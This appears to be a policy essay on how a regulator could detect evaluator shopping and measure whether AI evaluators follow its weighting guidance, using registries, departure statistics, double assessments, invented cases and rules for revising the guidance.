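Developers can improve their chances of a favorable result by trying several evaluators and publishing only the best result. This requires no threats and works even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four evaluators each independently have a 20 percent chance of passing a certain model. Trying all four instead of one raises the developer's chance of getting a pass from 20 percent to 59 percent (1 − 0.8⁴).

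Common scoring weights make it harder for developers to shop for a favorable evaluator, but a developer may still look for one that gives generous scores. The regulator would then see very high adoption of its guidance but no fall in the number of dangerous models that pass.

Developers may be favoring lenient evaluators if they switch evaluators after a bad result, if contracts end before the report is due, or if evaluators gain clients as their pass rates rise. Each of these can also have an innocent explanation. For example, a developer may switch because it needs an evaluator who knows biology, or because the first one was slow.

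Registration is the simplest remedy. Before testing starts, the evaluator would enter the model, the developer and the date in a public register, using a code name for an unreleased product. The evaluator would later add the result or the reason the work stopped. If the first three assessments of a model ended without a report, readers would be suspicious of the fourth. According to CIO Dive, California's new registry of AI auditors includes standards for independence and transparency. The legislature could expand it to hold these entries.

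Registration would not stop a developer, before signing a contract, from informally asking evaluators how they would weigh a certain set of scores. Random assignment would prevent this, but it would sometimes send a model to an evaluator with the wrong expertise. As a compromise, the regulator could choose randomly among the evaluators qualified to test that kind of model.

### Counting departures

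The regulator can calculate how often each evaluator departs from the guidance and whether those departures favor caution or release. This takes little extra work because the departure records already contain the information, but the small number of assessments is a difficulty.

If evaluators depart from the guidance in 10 percent of assessments, the chance of seeing no departure in 20 assessments is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. A regulator that sees none in 20 therefore can't rule out a rate of 10 percent. To reject that rate at the 5 percent level, it needs 29 assessments in a row without a departure, because 0.9²⁸ is 5.2 percent and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7 percent.

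| True departure rate | Chance of no departure in 5 assessments | Chance of no departure in 20 assessments | Assessments without a departure needed to reject the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | 14 |
| 30% | 17% | Under 0.1% | 9 |

An evaluator that assesses five models a year would need almost six years to complete 29 assessments. Six such evaluators could together provide that many in a year, but they would count as 29 separate observations only if each assessment is an independent decision. Suppose instead that one evaluator in ten always departs from the guidance and the others never do. The overall rate is still 10 percent, but the chance that a group of six includes none that depart is 53 percent (0.9⁶), no matter how many models they assess.

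Bias in the direction of an evaluator's departures from the guidance is even harder to detect. If an evaluator is equally likely to depart towards caution or release, five departures will all point the same way 6 percent of the time, and six will do so 3 percent of the time. The regulator needs at least six departures from one evaluator before a one-sided record is significant at the 5 percent level. At a departure rate of 10 percent and five assessments a year, collecting six would take about 12 years. Checking many evaluators also produces false alarms. If ten unbiased evaluators each made six departures, there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one had a completely one-sided record.

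The regulator should therefore treat a one-sided record as a reason to read the reports, but never as sufficient reason for a penalty. When evaluators rarely depart from the guidance, the weights they wrote down before reading it can help show whether they agree with it or are afraid to depart from it. If an evaluator's own cyber weight was 25 percent and it uses 40 percent in every report without comment, it may have changed its mind or it may be afraid. Someone outside the agency could run an anonymous survey asking evaluators why they follow the guidance.

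### Assessing the same model twice

In a blind double assessment, two evaluators test the same model and neither sees the other's work until both have finished. Comparing their results shows how much the conclusion depends on the evaluator, and whether any disagreement comes from the scores they gave or how they weighted them.

Suppose one evaluator gives Model M its usual scores, uses the suggested weights and gets 57. Another scores cyber at 50 instead of 40, moves 0.10 of the weight from cyber to safeguards, and gets 64. How much of the 7-point gap is attributed to the weights and how much to the scores depends on which is changed first. Applying the second evaluator's weights to the first one's scores gives 61, which attributes 4 points to the weights and 3 to the scores. Applying the first evaluator's weights to the second one's scores also gives 61, but this attributes 4 points to the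 scores and 3 to the weights. The regulator should do both calculations and average the results, which here attributes 3.5 points to each.

Double assessment cannot show which evaluator is right when the two disagree, and two that agree may share a mistake. It also cannot show what effect the guidance had, because both evaluators have read it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most limited audit would cost \$300,000 to \$600,000, so repeating six assessments a year at that price would cost \$1.8 million to \$3.6 million. The regulator should choose the six at random, since developers and evaluators would behave differently if they knew which models it would check.

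### Invented cases

A much cheaper test uses written cases. The regulator could show the draft guidance to a randomly chosen half of the evaluators' staff, then give everyone short descriptions of imaginary models with fixed scores and ask them how much weight to give each score. Because the half is chosen at random, a clear difference between the two groups' weights would be evidence that the guidance had an effect.

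Suppose the guidance suggests 40 percent for cyber. Twenty people without it choose 28 percent on average, and twenty people with it choose 34. The guidance has moved the average 6 of the 12 points toward 40, so the adoption rate (λ) is 0.5. But if individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, and the data are consistent with anything from no effect to full adoption.

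The regulator can get a more precise estimate from the same 40 people by asking everyone for weights twice. Half of them see the guidance before their second answer, and the rest reconsider without it. Comparing how much each person changed removes most of the variation between people. If the changes have a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error falls to about 2.5 points, and λ is probably between 0.3 and 0.7.

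Invented cases can also include traps. One might describe a model that runs only on an isolated laboratory computer, where a cyber weight of 40 percent makes little sense. People who still use 40 percent are probably deferring to the regulator. Another case might appear twice with the same scores but different developers' names, one of them a client of the evaluator. If the weights change with the name, the developer's identity is influencing the evaluator's judgment, which its real reports might not reveal for years.

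The obvious weakness of this comparison is that evaluators know they are being tested and may behave better than they would with a client waiting. The cases also come with fixed scores, so the comparison can't show whether an evaluator would keep the suggested weights and adjust the scores instead. The regulator has to run the comparison on the draft guidance, because after publication it will struggle to find evaluators who haven't seen it.

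### Introducing guidance in stages

A regulator can also give guidance to some evaluators before others and compare the groups in the meantime. As in the US patent office's study, this helps separate the effect of the guidance from general trends, such as increased worry about cyberattacks after a new model appears.

With very few evaluators, even a perfect result is weak evidence that the guidance works. If the regulator randomly assigns three of six evaluators to receive the guidance first, there are 20 ways to choose them. Even if all three then give cyber more weight than any of the other three, a result that clear would happen by chance 1 time in 20, or 1 time in 10 if the regulator would have been equally interested in the opposite result. With twelve evaluators, there are 924 ways to choose the first six, so a result that clear is much less likely to happen by chance.

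Withholding the guidance from half the evaluators would also conflict with the case for publishing it, and would let developers choose which group assesses them. It is better to publish all the guidance on one type of risk, then all the guidance on the next. The regulator could issue advice on weighing capability against safeguards for cyber risk in January and for biological risk in July, then check whether evaluators change how they treat cyber risk first. This avoids secrecy, but evaluators may apply the cyber advice to biological risk before July, which would hide part of the effect.

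All these methods measure how evaluators behave, not whether their conclusions are right. To test the conclusions without waiting for a disaster, the regulator could ask evaluators to include in each report predictions that can be checked within months. For example, an evaluator might give a 30 percent chance that outsiders will find a way past the model's cyber filter within 60 days of release. If outsiders do so for most of the models given that figure, the evaluator is overrating safeguards.

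### What should trigger a revision

SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them to reflect changes in state law, technology, industry standards and best practices. It sets no interval for these reviews and doesn't mention incidents. Guidance on weighting needs more precise review rules, because a regulator that has defended a number in public may be slow to notice that the number is wrong.

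The regulator could commit in advance to open a review within 30 days if:

- a model that evaluators passed contributes to serious harm or a near miss;
- someone steals a frontier model;
- three evaluators depart from the same weight for the same reason;
- a new kind of model falls outside the published scales.

A trigger should start a review without deciding its result. Suppose evaluators accept a 2 percent chance that each model they pass will be involved in a serious incident. After 20 releases, there is a 33 percent chance of at least one incident even if every estimate was correct. The chance of two or more is only 6 percent, so that would be much stronger evidence of a mistake.

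The regulator also has to check whether the weights caused the wrong conclusion. If a model scored 80 on cyber and then carried out an attack that it should not have been capable of, the score was wrong. Giving cyber more weight would have raised the model's combined score and made it easier to pass. Revising the weights makes sense only if better weights, applied to the scores evaluators had at the time, would have changed the conclusion without failing many models that proved harmless.

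Fixed review dates catch problems that cause no incident, such as a weight that holds back useful models. A reasonable rule is to review the guidance after 12 months or 30 assessments, whichever comes first. More frequent changes make the guidance harder to evaluate, because departures from an old version are weak evidence about a new one. If the regulator changes the weights every six months and receives 15 reports in that time, it has a 21 percent chance of seeing no departures even when the true departure rate is 10 percent. It can reduce this problem by changing as few weights as possible and using some of the same invented cases for every version.

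### Expiry, and assessments under way

Guidance should also expire, perhaps 18 months after publication, unless the regulator renews it. Otherwise a busy agency may leave an old number in place, and evaluators' judgments will keep moving towards it. To renew the guidance, the regulator should have to publish a summary of the departures, test the weights on recent models and reply to the main objections.

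If the guidance expires, evaluators would use their own weights and keep reporting them. Many would probably still use the old guidance's weights, so the regulator should mark the document as expired and explain whether it lacked time to renew it or lost confidence in the weights. Any floor the regulator has set in a binding rule should stay in force until the regulator changes that rule.

A revision will sometimes arrive in the middle of an assessment. For example, a model might score 60 for biology, 50 for cyber, 54 for loss of control and 90 for safeguards. With cyber weighted at 40 percent and safeguards at 15 percent, its combined score is 59 and it fails. If the revised guidance moves 5 percentage points of weight from cyber to safeguards, the score rises to 61 and the model passes. A developer that had read the draft revision would want to delay its assessment by a month so that the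 new weights applied. If the revision moved weight in the other direction, the developer would want to finish the assessment before it took effect.

The fairest default is the version of the guidance that is current when the evaluator registers the assessment. If a new version appears before the report is final, the evaluator should give the results under both versions and explain which it prefers. A developer could still time the registration to get a favorable version, but readers will see when the choice of version decided the result. When a serious incident prompts a revision, the regulator should ask evaluators to use the new version for all unfinished assessments, because a model that has not been released can still be held back.

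Released models are harder to deal with. The regulator can recalculate their published scores in an afternoon and list the models that would now fail. It can then ask the original evaluator, or preferably a different one, to reassess them, starting with the most widely used. It should not treat every model on the list as dangerous, since the tests may be old and the developer may have improved the safeguards.
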